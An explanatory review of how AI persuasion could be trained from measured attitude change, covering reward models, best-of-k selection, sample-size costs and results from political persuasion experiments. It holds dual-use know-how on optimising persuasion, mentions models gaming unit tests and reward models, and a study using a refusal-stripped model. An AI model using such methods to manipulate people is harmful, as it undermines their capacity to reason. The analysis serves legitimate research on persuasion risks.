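# Feedback signals for training AI persuasion and social engineering

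## What is a feedback signal, and why is persuasion said to lack a fast one?

Persuasion is changing what a person believes, prefers or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, points out that existing AI systems persuade people to buy products, watch videos and click on search results, and that even systems not designed to persuade may do so. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also hold a conversation with the persuadee, the person a human or an AI is trying to persuade.

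How good AI systems become at persuasion depends in part on feedback. A feedback signal is any measurement of success that developers can use to improve a model. For some tasks, a computer can provide this signal within seconds by checking a proof or running a program. Measuring persuasion requires talking to a person and then finding out whether their beliefs or behavior changed. Some people who write about AI conclude that persuasion will therefore lag well behind mathematics and programming, while others think it is one of the easiest things to train.

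### Learning from a score

An LLM first learns from a huge body of general text, and any training developers apply after that is called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual stages, which begin with imitation and end with methods that learn from scores.

In supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage, developers choose good examples, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until it produces text like them. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The model writes several answers to a task, and a scorer gives each one a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. Developers need a way to recognise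 good answers, but they don't have to write any for the model to copy.

For tasks with an automatic check, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the objective in a form that amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here y is the model's answer, y* is the reference answer, and the first term is the average score from the checker. The second term measures how far the model's answering behavior, π_θ, has drifted from that of a reference model, π_ref, and the constant β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The procedure isn't specific to mathematics or code. It could also train a model to persuade if someone could supply a measurement of how far a person's opinion moved, to use in place of the "verify" score.

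A feedback signal is easier to supply for coding than for persuasion. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, the trainer can use a unit test, a short program that feeds the function inputs and compares its outputs with the right ones. The test returns pass or fail in seconds, costs almost nothing, and can run in thousands of copies at once. If the task is to change someone's mind about a tax, the trainer must find a person who disagrees, ask their opinion, let the model talk with them for several minutes, and ask again. The second answer may differ because of the conversation, or because people don't rate their opinions exactly the same way twice. Comparing two ways of arguing also takes many people, because nobody can replay a conversation with one sentence changed.

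A standard way to avoid asking a human about every output is to train a second model, the reward model, on past outcomes to predict the reward of a new text. The prediction takes only a moment, so it replaces a slow signal with a fast one, but the signal then includes the reward model's errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says the key advantage of automatic checks is that they avoid these errors.

A reward model is useful even if the main model is never trained again. In best-of-k selection, the main model generates k candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the persuadee sees only the highest-scoring one. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) uses "reward modeling" for this whole arrangement and counts it as a kind of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning. These terms can mislead because the selection does not change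 the main model's weights.

### The verifier's law, and one property more

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His "verifier's law" also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Tasks differ in how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. Checking a finished sudoku is trivial, though solving it takes a while. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checking, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a graded reward that ranks solutions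 instead of passing or failing them. When a task has all five, a model can be trained over many steps and learn a lot from each.

This law is loose. Wei gives no unit for measuring verifiability. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed, and nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. He is surely right that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, but this means the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law also concerns training on the task itself, and a model might pick up a skill as a by-product of training on something else.

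Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written enough test cases, checking any new solution is quick. A reward model built from thousands of past conversations is an attempt to do the same for persuasion.

His fourth property, low noise, means that the check tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible. This combines two kinds of error that affect training differently. Write the score of a reply as s = q + b + e, where q is the quality that the trainer cares about, b is a systematic error and e is random scatter. Averaging over n independent persuadees shrinks the typical size of e in proportion to 1/√n, so a trainer can reduce noise by paying for more persuadees, but this doesn't reduce b. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, whether the high score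 comes from q or from b. Validity, meaning whether the signal measures what the trainer wants, should therefore be listed separately as a sixth property.

Even for code, tests that are fast, cheap and consistent can pass the wrong solution. *TritonRL* (2025), a paper on training models to write kernels (small programs that run directly on graphics chips), describes models that passed the unit tests by calling ready-made library components instead of writing the kernel.

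| Property | Unit test for code | Ten-minute chat, then an opinion question |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | Yes, once the tests exist | Only after the trainer picks a definition of success |
| Speed | Seconds | Minutes; weeks if the change has to last |
| Scalability | Limited by computers | Limited by willing people |
| Low noise | Nearly always the same verdict | Answers wander, and people differ |
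| Graded reward | Pass or fail, unless one counts the share of tests passed | A scale from 0 to 100 |
| Validity | Good, with gaps that a model can exploit | Depends on whether the trainer wants a stated opinion, a belief or a vote |

The conversation loses on most rows, though on graded reward it comes out ahead.

Researchers who test models for persuasive ability already trade speed against validity. The speaker in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says automated tests are the most common kind because evaluators can run them regularly. Some of these tests put the model in conversation with a simulated user. The speaker places trials with real participants at the opposite end of the list of methods. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026)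 object that a test with simulated users is only as good as the simulation, because manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their view.

### Who says the signal is missing, and who says it is everywhere

Commenters on online forums about AI risk regularly claim that persuasion lacks a fast feedback signal. One expects superhuman mathematics and programming to arrive long before superhuman persuasion. This commenter grants that reinforcement learning could improve persuasion but thinks the feedback loop is pretty long. Another argues that post-training cannot improve persuasion step by step because there is no scalable way to measure how persuasive a given reply was, and that reach on social media is no substitute. A third says that today's models get almost no practice at influencing live humans, and that to provide it a developer would have to hire a great many people or find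 a stand-in, such as other AIs to argue with. This writer guesses that good data would be extremely expensive and the stand-ins poor, but allows that general intelligence might bring social skill without much practice.

These claims differ in strength. A slow feedback loop is inconvenient, but a reward model may shorten it, and a high price can be met with a larger budget. Having no scalable measure at all would prevent training, but that claim is also the easiest to refute with a counterexample.

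Possible counterexamples include advertisers, who count clicks and purchases; campaigns, which test messages before paying to spread them; and platforms, which log what keeps people watching. Beth Barnes's 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* concludes, contrary to the forum commenters, that persuasion is well suited to machine learning because it needs only a short planning horizon and yields large volumes of feedback. Barnes names two sources of feedback. One is the A/B test, which shows different versions of a message to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. The other is paying people to chat with the model and then report their opinions. She calculates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats.

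That comes to about $3.33 per verdict before other costs, which is expensive compared with a unit test, but a large company could afford it. The delay is a bigger problem than the price. With 10,000 people chatting at once, a model could go through 3,000 rounds of trial and correction in 500 hours, or about three weeks. If each round required another week to check whether the new opinion had lasted, the same 3,000 rounds would take more than 57 years. A sensible developer would instead collect the delayed answers once, fit a reward model to them and train against its predictions. The success of the training would then depend on how accurate those predictions were.

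Barnes acknowledges that asking people what they think right after a persuasion attempt, though easy, captures only short-term effects, and that people may not believe what they say they believe. Data on lasting changes that affect how people act is harder to get, though she thinks follow-up surveys and records of users' behavior over time could provide some.

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, goes further and uses persuasion as a standard example of a goal that is easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many strategies and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. On this view, honest advice lacks feedback far more than persuasion does. Christiano assumes that the experimenter can see which strategies work on Bob,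 which is difficult when the ballot is secret.

A more recent forum essay, *What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion*, argues that developers are already training chatbots to persuade, whether they mean to or not. Human testers reward answers that convince them, and ChatGPT regularly asks users which of two replies they prefer. The essay goes too far in concluding that the answers people choose are necessarily the more persuasive ones. A user may prefer a reply because it is correct, shorter or kinder, and can prefer it without changing their mind. Still, these choices do provide a feedback signal, and developers get a lot of it.

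### What would count as success

People disagree about this partly because they have different outcomes in mind. Those who imagine an AI turning a committed opponent into a lasting supporter will consider the feedback very slow, while those who imagine it getting someone to click on an advertisement won't see a problem.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish kinds of influence by the means they use. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the persuadee free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses the persuadee's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is the special case that deliberately causes a false belief. They treat coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, as related but distinct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation slightly differently,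 as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and notes that the distinction is contentious in practice. For example, a persuader who cites five true statistics and omits a sixth has not lied, but *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives this selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line.

An opinion score goes up by the same amount whether a good argument or an invented number changed someone's mind, so training on the score alone favours whatever mixture of the two works. This is one way a model could come to manipulate people without anyone intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says nobody can yet rule out that possibility, because manipulation has no agreed definition and cannot be reliably measured.

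Social engineering is narrower than persuasion. It means deceiving a person into an act that harms them or their organisation, such as opening a malicious link or sending money. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several official definitions in its glossary entry *social engineering*. Some cover only tricking a person into revealing information such as a password. The definition from NIST's digital identity guidelines also covers gaining unauthorised access or committing fraud by winning the victim's confidence and trust. An attacker doesn't need an opinion survey to tell whether an attempt to get a password worked, because they can see whether the password arrived.

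This difference between what people think and what they do also exists in legitimate persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues ask participants to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, then test whether they will make a commitment in principle, and then whether they will commit money. A person can agree that a policy is good, say they would sign a petition for it, and never sign. Some actions can be measured faster than beliefs. A website logs a click at once, while confirming that someone has settled into a new belief may take weeks.

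## How is a change of mind measured, and what does each measurement cost?

Researchers usually measure persuasion with a randomised experiment and a short questionnaire. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues report three such experiments, with 76,977 UK adults in total. Each participant read a policy statement, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. They then rated, from 0 to 100, whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. Their first rating was the average of the three answers, with the "bad idea" answer reversed.

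Most participants, chosen at random, then talked to a language model instructed to win them over to the policy, while a control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats, office work or iPhones. The persuasive conversations ran for two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. Everyone then answered the same three questions again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp). If both groups start at 55, and the persuaded group ends at 66 and the control group at 57, the effect is 9 pp, because two of the eleven points would have come without any persuasion.

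*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same procedure to compare AI with human persuaders. A matching system assigned each arriving participant at random to an AI or to a human who was logged in and waiting. The median persuasive conversation took 14 minutes.

Some people leave before the second rating. If they are mostly people the persuader annoyed, the remaining ratings overstate its effect. In the *Levers* experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after random assignment. When Hackenburg and colleagues counted all of them as unmoved, the effect of the most persuasive unmodified model fell only from 11.8 to 11.5 pp. Dropout is a greater concern in training than in research, because a model rewarded only for completed surveys could raise its score by driving stubborn people away.

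### Why one person's change is a poor reward

The obvious reward for a single conversation, the persuadee's second rating minus their first, is very noisy. In a pilot study for *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), opinions moved by an average of 0.91 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation (SD, the typical distance from the average) of 1.43. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the participants would have moved the wrong way despite the large average effect. Some of this spread reflects real differences in how people react to the same argument, and some comes from inconsistent answers. A trainer who sees only one conversation can't separate either from the quality of the arguments.

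The raw change also depends heavily on where the person started. Someone who answers 15 today may usually feel closer to 25, and will probably give a higher number next time whatever happens in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In one of the *Levers* experiments, the best-fitting line for participants who talked with open-source models without any persuasion training was

$$\text{second rating} = 19.6 + 0.79 \times \text{first rating}$$

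A person who starts at 20 should therefore end at about 35, a gain of 15.4 points, while a person who starts at 80 should gain only 2.8. The difference comes partly from regression to the mean and partly from opponents having more room to move toward the persuader's side. A model trained on the raw change would get more than five times as much reward for talking to an opponent as for talking to a supporter, whatever it said.

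The remedy is to compare the second rating with the one the line predicts. Suppose one person goes from 20 to 40 and another from 80 to 88. The first person's rating rises more, but it ends 4.6 points above the prediction, while the second person's ends 5.2 points above, so the second conversation was slightly more effective.

This adjustment also removes noise. Let σ be the SD of the ratings, the same before and after, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's two ratings. The variance left in each possible measure is

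$$\text{second rating alone: } \sigma^2 \qquad \text{raw change: } 2\sigma^2(1-\rho) \qquad \text{adjusted rating: } \sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$$

When the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the raw change has 40% of the variance of the second rating alone, and the adjusted rating has 36%. When the correlation is below 0.5, the raw change has more variance than the second rating alone. The adjusted rating never has more variance than either. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* planned its experiment on the assumption that information known about participants beforehand would explain half the variance, which halves the number of people needed.

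Adjustment doesn't correct for answers given to please the experimenter. A participant who has spent ten minutes hearing one side of an argument can guess which answer the experimenter hopes for. Comparison with a control group doesn't remove this bias, because nobody has pushed the control group towards any view of the policy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of the AI's effect remained five to ten months later, and argue that this is hard to explain by inattention or politeness. That seems right for the part of the effect that lasted, but that part was small, and politeness could still account for some of the rest. Because politeness is a systematic error, a model trained on these ratings might learn to make people reluctant to contradict it.

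### How many people a comparison takes

Suppose a developer has two versions of a model and wants to know whether one is more persuasive. The standard formula for the number of people who must talk with each version is

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\text{SD}}{d}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\text{SD}}{d}\right)^2$$

Here d is the difference the developer wants to detect, and SD is the spread between people after adjusting for their first ratings. The 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) works through a case with an SD of about 6 and a difference of 2 and gets 142 people per group, the same as the formula.

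The *Levers* results give a realistic SD for conversations about politics. In the third experiment, 5,271 people talked with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 5,348 with the March 2025 version. The later version was 3.5 pp more persuasive, with a standard error of 0.30. The standard error of a difference is the SD multiplied by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), so the SD must have been about 15.5 points.

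Hackenburg and colleagues paid the participants they recruited as persuadees about £12 an hour. If the conversation and questions together take 20 minutes, each participant costs £4, before the recruitment platform's fees and the cost of running the model.

| Difference to detect | Something of about that size in the *Levers* experiments | People per group | Pay for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
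| 10 pp | A persuasive conversation instead of a neutral one | 38 | £300 |
| 2.3 pp | Telling the model to use facts and evidence instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 713 | £5,700 |
| 0.5 pp | Giving the model personal information about the persuadee | 15,100 | £121,000 |

With a more cautious SD of 20, the three group sizes rise to 63, about 1,190 and about 25,000.

The number of people a study needs grows with the square of the precision required, so detecting a difference half as large costs four times as much. A developer can find out whether a model persuades anyone at all for a few hundred pounds. Confirming a half-point improvement costs 400 times as much, and a developer who improves a model in many small steps would have to pay that at every step.

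The half-point comparison would also take more than five weeks at the pace of the third *Levers* experiment, which recruited 19,812 people in a little over three weeks, or roughly 800 a day. The supply of willing people is limited too. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and only 42,357 different people filled the 76,977 places.

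Many persuasion experiments are much smaller than this. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which studied spoken conversations, planned for about 70 people per group. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) planned for 731 people across five groups, or about 146 in each. If their outcomes were as noisy as the *Levers* ratings, these experiments could reliably detect differences of about 7 percentage points with groups of 70 and about 5 with groups of 146. Groups of these sizes are large enough to show that a persuasive chat beats a neutral one, but too small to rule out a difference of two or three points between training methods. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally persuasive.

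Researchers can also collect more answers from each person. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested its procedure on 35 people and used the results to simulate the full experiment 1,000 times. In the simulations, asking each participant ten questions worked better than asking five. Ten answers from one person cost much less than one answer from each of ten people, but they provide less information because a person who is easily swayed on one question is likely to be easily swayed on the next.

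### Proving an improvement and training one

These calculations don't estimate how much data it takes to *train* a more persuasive model. A signal too noisy to judge a single reply can still be useful for learning, though people often assume otherwise.

A test that compares version A with version B uses each conversation to estimate one effect, while a reward model can use the same conversation to learn about many. Suppose that half of 20,000 conversations open with a statistic, half ask the persuadee about their own experience, half use short messages, and so on for twenty features that vary independently. Each feature splits the same conversations differently, into 10,000 with it and 10,000 without. With an SD of 15.5, the typical error in estimating any one feature's effect is then about 0.2 pp. Separate experiments for all twenty features would take 400,000 conversations to reach that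 precision.

This works even if individual labels are inaccurate, as long as their errors are unrelated to the features and so average out. But if a model tends to quote statistics to people who already seem convinced, statistics will look more persuasive than they are. Random assignment helps with this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised which of eight persuasion strategies the prompt asked for and whether the model received information about the persuadee. Training doesn't need a control group, because subtracting the same baseline from every conversation doesn't change which ones score highest.

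The reward model in the *Levers* experiments was trained on 56,283 conversations, which would cost about £225,000 at £4 each. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the expert study, has a policy that bars the researchers from sharing their remaining transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with persuasion outcomes could help someone train a persuasive model.

Noise does more harm when a trainer picks out individual conversations as examples to imitate. Hackenburg and colleagues chose examples for supervised fine-tuning by predicting each person's final rating from their first rating, the issue, their demographics and a few other variables, then keeping the quarter of conversations that beat the prediction by most. If the conversations' true persuasiveness had an SD of 3 pp, and luck and personal differences made up the rest of the 15.5, the chosen conversations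 would have beaten the prediction by about 20 points on average. Less than one of those points would have come from a better conversation, and the rest from luck and differences between persuadees.

### Sending more people to the promising messages

An experiment with equal groups assigns as many participants to the worst message as to the best. Adaptive designs use the results as they arrive to assign most later participants to the messages that are doing well.

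One such design eliminates messages in rounds. Suppose a campaign has 16 messages and can pay 6,400 people. Splitting them equally gives each message 400 readers. The campaign could instead show each message to 100 people, drop the worse half, show the remaining eight to 200 new people each, and keep halving the messages and doubling the readers per message until the last two get 800 new readers each. Each finalist will then have had 1,500 readers in total. With an SD of 15.5, the typical error in the comparison between the finalists falls from 1.1 pp to under 0.6 pp, for the same money. Thompson sampling, another common method, updates the assignment continuously instead of in rounds. Each new participant gets a given message with a probability equal to the current estimate of its chance of being the best.

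Adaptive designs can drop an excellent message early through bad luck, because the typical error in comparing two messages is still 2.2 percentage points after 100 readers each. The winner will usually look better than it is, because good luck helped it survive, so a fair estimate of its effect needs fresh participants. These designs also need quick results, since each round has to wait for the previous round's ratings.

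Hackenburg and colleagues ran an elimination contest of this kind with human persuaders in place of messages. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 people from Prolific held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 persuadees, and the best performers in each round went on to the next. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. Those 87 moved opinions by 7.2 pp compared with the control group, while a fresh sample of ordinary Prolific workers moved them by 4.7 pp.

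A noisy signal seems to have been good enough to find better persuaders. An average entrant had only about eight conversations. If the noise was similar to that in the *Levers* experiments, the typical error in one entrant's score was about 5.5 pp, more than the whole effect of an ordinary worker, so many good persuaders must have been eliminated early. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the selected group earned £24 an hour instead of £12, competed for a top prize of £1,000 instead of a £10 bonus, had four days' notice, and had already practised for about three hours in the tournament itself. Some of the extra 2.5 points probably came from these advantages.

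### What the scores taught the debaters

The tournament used scores to choose people but taught them little, since entrants learned only whether they had advanced. In a later part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the scores themselves to elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters had already taken part in the first experiment, where nobody told them how persuasive they had been.

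Of the 56 debaters, 43 came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. A software tool showed them transcripts of their past conversations and how far each conversation had shifted the persuadee's attitude. They could also chat with the AI that had outperformed them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in those conversations. They then argued the same issues again, with new incentives of the same kind.

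With coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation (about 1.6 extra claims). But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +2.5, p = .20). If the coaching had no effect, a change at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in five.

This result is too imprecise to show that people, and perhaps models, can't learn much from measured attitude change. An interval this wide implies that the experiment would reliably detect only gains of about 2.1 pp or more. A real improvement of 2 pp, nearly as much as the *Levers* experiments got from their best prompt, would fit the data.

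The result also doesn't show that the scores caused any gain. The coaching combined scores with examples of what the AI would say, and no comparison group made a second attempt without coaching. By the second attempt, the debaters had also done about 16 hours of paid research instead of 8 and had more live practice. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) addressed this problem by randomly assigning novice counsellors to practice with or without feedback, so that the difference between the groups would show what the feedback added. A similar trial with debaters could give everyone their transcripts and only half of them the scores.

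Debaters could learn very little from their scores, which may help explain the small gain that Hackenburg and colleagues call surprising. Each debater had about 20 past conversations. If they used one tactic in ten of them and a different tactic in the other ten, the typical error in the difference between the two averages would be about 7 pp, given an SD of 15.5. A tactic that was really 3 pp better would therefore often look worse. Comparing debaters was no more informative, because the researchers' statistical model put the spread in their persuasiveness at zero, which probably means that it was too small to measure. The AI's example replies, which were visibly full of facts, are a better explanation than the scores for the extra claims in the debaters' messages.

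A reward model can learn from thousands of times as many conversations as a debater had. Models can also apply more of what they learn because they write faster than the debaters, who took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply. That pace limited how many facts the debaters could add to a conversation, even when they knew that facts worked.

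## What happened when models were trained on measured attitude change?

Language models become more persuasive as they grow, even if nobody trains them to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten US political issues, and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 US adults. A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters (weights), moved opinions by 5.8 pp. Larger models did better, but only in line with the logarithm of their size. If one model has N₁ parameters and another has N₂, the expected difference between their effects is

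$$1.26 \times \ln\left(\frac{N_2}{N_1}\right) \text{ pp}$$

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 percentage points, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.9. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading commercial models in the experiment, weren't significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters.

The researchers predict that making models larger will soon stop making them more persuasive, at least in single messages. They base this on an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, not on the logarithmic curve, in which every doubling of size adds the same amount. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on the assigned issue and argued for the assigned side. After they adjusted for these scores, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. Small models seem to have been less persuasive mostly because they sometimes failed to write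 the requested message. The leading models never failed, so they had no room to improve in that way. But nobody had trained any of these models to persuade, and the researchers acknowledge that models with such training might be more persuasive.

### Larger models in conversation

The *Levers* experiments, published in *Science* in 2025, covered 19 models and 707 political issues. They moved from single messages to conversations, which persuade people more, and added training on the attitude ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's scale by the compute used to train it on general text. Across models without persuasion training, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.59 percentage points more persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

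The gain was 1.83 pp among the open models, which offer the cleanest comparison because the researchers gave them all the same basic chat training. Among commercial models, whose developers post-train them in different and undisclosed ways, the gain was 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 pp and xAI's Grok-3 by only 9.1 pp, although outside estimates put Grok-3's training compute about twelve times higher.

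### From ratings to replies

Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They made training examples from the first turn of each conversation, the first two turns, the first three, and so on. The model's main task was to predict from each example how persuasive the whole conversation would be. The label for an opening exchange therefore came from a rating that the persuadee gave several minutes later, so the model could learn which openings tended to lead to persuasive conversations.

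The training also included side tasks, such as predicting the persuadee's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how much they would say they had learned. The researchers added these tasks only to keep the reward model from memorising the noise in a single number. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o adapted through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

In the later experiments, best-of-k selection ran afresh at every turn, with 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model looked at the conversation so far with each candidate added and predicted the final outcome. If h is the conversation so far and y₁ to y_k are the candidates, the system sends

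$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} \hat{V}(h, y_i)$$

where V̂ is the predicted persuasiveness of the whole conversation.

The gain from best-of-k selection depends on how much the candidates differ, so it is almost zero when a model's drafts are nearly the same. The gain also grows more slowly as candidates are added. If the candidates' true persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with it, the chosen reply will beat an average one by about 1.63rσ with 12 candidates, 1.87rσ with 20, and only 2.51rσ with 100.

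### What selection and imitation added

The second experiment tested selection and supervised fine-tuning, separately and together, on two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, which have 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. It tested only selection on the commercial models. The table shows effects in percentage points compared with the control group.

| Model | Experiment | Unmodified | Selection | Fine-tuning | Both |
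|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 5.93 | 8.97 | 6.72 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 7.64 | 9.76 | 7.81 | 9.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | – | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | – | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | – | – |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | – | – |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | – | – |

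Across the two Llama models, selection by the reward model added 2.32 percentage points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). This is strong evidence that a reward model can learn something useful from noisy attitude ratings. It also shows that post-training can improve persuasion, contrary to what the forum commenter thought. The delay wasn't prohibitive, as the researchers began testing the reward model on new people on 7 March 2025, less than two months after the first experiment ended on 12 January.

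Fine-tuning added only 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = .23). This fits the earlier arithmetic on noise, since imitating a conversation that scored well by chance doesn't make a model more persuasive. The reward model learned from the same ratings, but it used all the conversations and could average out much of the noise.

For the commercial models, selection added 0.63 pp on average, with no gain in the second experiment (−0.08 pp) and a gain of 0.80 pp in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose from. That is plausible, but the results for individual commercial models are too imprecise to show which ones benefit most.

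### How strong is targeted post-training?

The gain from post-training varied widely between models, so "modest with scale, strong with targeted post-training" is too simple a summary of these results. The largest gain, the 51% reported in the paper's abstract, was for Llama 8B, the least persuasive model in the table, which rose from 5.93 to 8.97 pp. The gain was 28% for Llama 405B and about 6% for the commercial models.

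Selection made Llama 8B, a model that can run on a laptop, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could use these methods to get around the safeguards on commercial models. However, their full system needed more than a laptop, because every reply took 12 drafts from Llama and 12 scores from a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's computers. Somebody could train an open model to do the scoring, but we can't tell from these experiments how well that would work.

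The paper's largest gain from post-training alone was 3.50 pp, between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. This figure pools conversations with and without selection, and the gap between the unmodified versions was 3.15 pp. Neither number measures the effect of training on attitude ratings. The researchers attribute the gap to general post-training by OpenAI, which hasn't disclosed what that training involved. The gap is good evidence that post-training can matter more than scale in leading models, but not that training for persuasion does.

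Prompting models to use facts and evidence added 2.29 pp, or 27%, which is about as much as the reward model added to the Llama models. The prompt required one paragraph of instructions, while the reward model required tens of thousands of conversations. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that selection on attitude data helped weak models a lot and strong models a little.

### What fuller training might add

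Hackenburg and colleagues say these gains are likely a lower bound, because selecting across strategies would probably work better. The persuading model wrote all its candidates under one randomly assigned strategy. If that strategy was storytelling, for example, the reward model could only pick the best story and couldn't choose statistics instead.

Selection is also weaker than full reinforcement learning, because it can only choose among replies that the model already tends to write. If a model would write an unusually persuasive reply once in a thousand attempts, that reply has about a 2% chance of appearing among 20 candidates. Reinforcement learning could adjust the weights until the model wrote it regularly. It could also run in repeated cycles, using new conversations to correct the reward model's mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues ran only one cycle, so even in the third experiment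 the reward model had learned only from conversations in the first.

But stronger optimisation would also exploit the reward model's errors more, so the extra gain could be much smaller than the increase in the model's scores unless the developer keeps paying for new human ratings.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, a study from October 2026, did change the weights, though on a much smaller scale. It trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose usual refusals had been mostly removed. In the first of three stages, the model learned to imitate conspiracy websites, because it still refused to make texts more persuasive. The second stage fine-tuned it on arguments from a dataset published by Anthropic. The third used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts, one better than the other, without a separate reward model. Each pair contained two arguments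 for the same claim, one of which had shifted readers' ratings by over two points more than the other.

The method, identity preference optimisation, minimises the average of

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here y_w is the winning argument, y_l is the losing one, and each probability is conditioned on the claim. Training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with the reference model π_ref, until the gap reaches a target set by τ. Only this stage used measured attitude change, since the fine-tuning stage trained the model to imitate the arguments.

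The researchers then had 835 people read texts on ten issues, with each person reading texts from only one source. Ratings shifted by an average of 0.103 for the model trained only on conspiracy websites, 0.178 after the persuasive fine-tuning and 0.185 after preference optimisation. The gain from fine-tuning is fairly clear (0.30 standard deviations, p = .006), but the further gain from preference optimisation is not (0.03 standard deviations, p = .81).

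Preference optimisation may still be useful for persuasion. The 95% interval for its contribution runs from about −0.05 to +0.06, and the upper end is close to the whole gain from fine-tuning. The preference pairs also came from the dataset that the model had already learned to imitate, so it may have had little left to learn from them.

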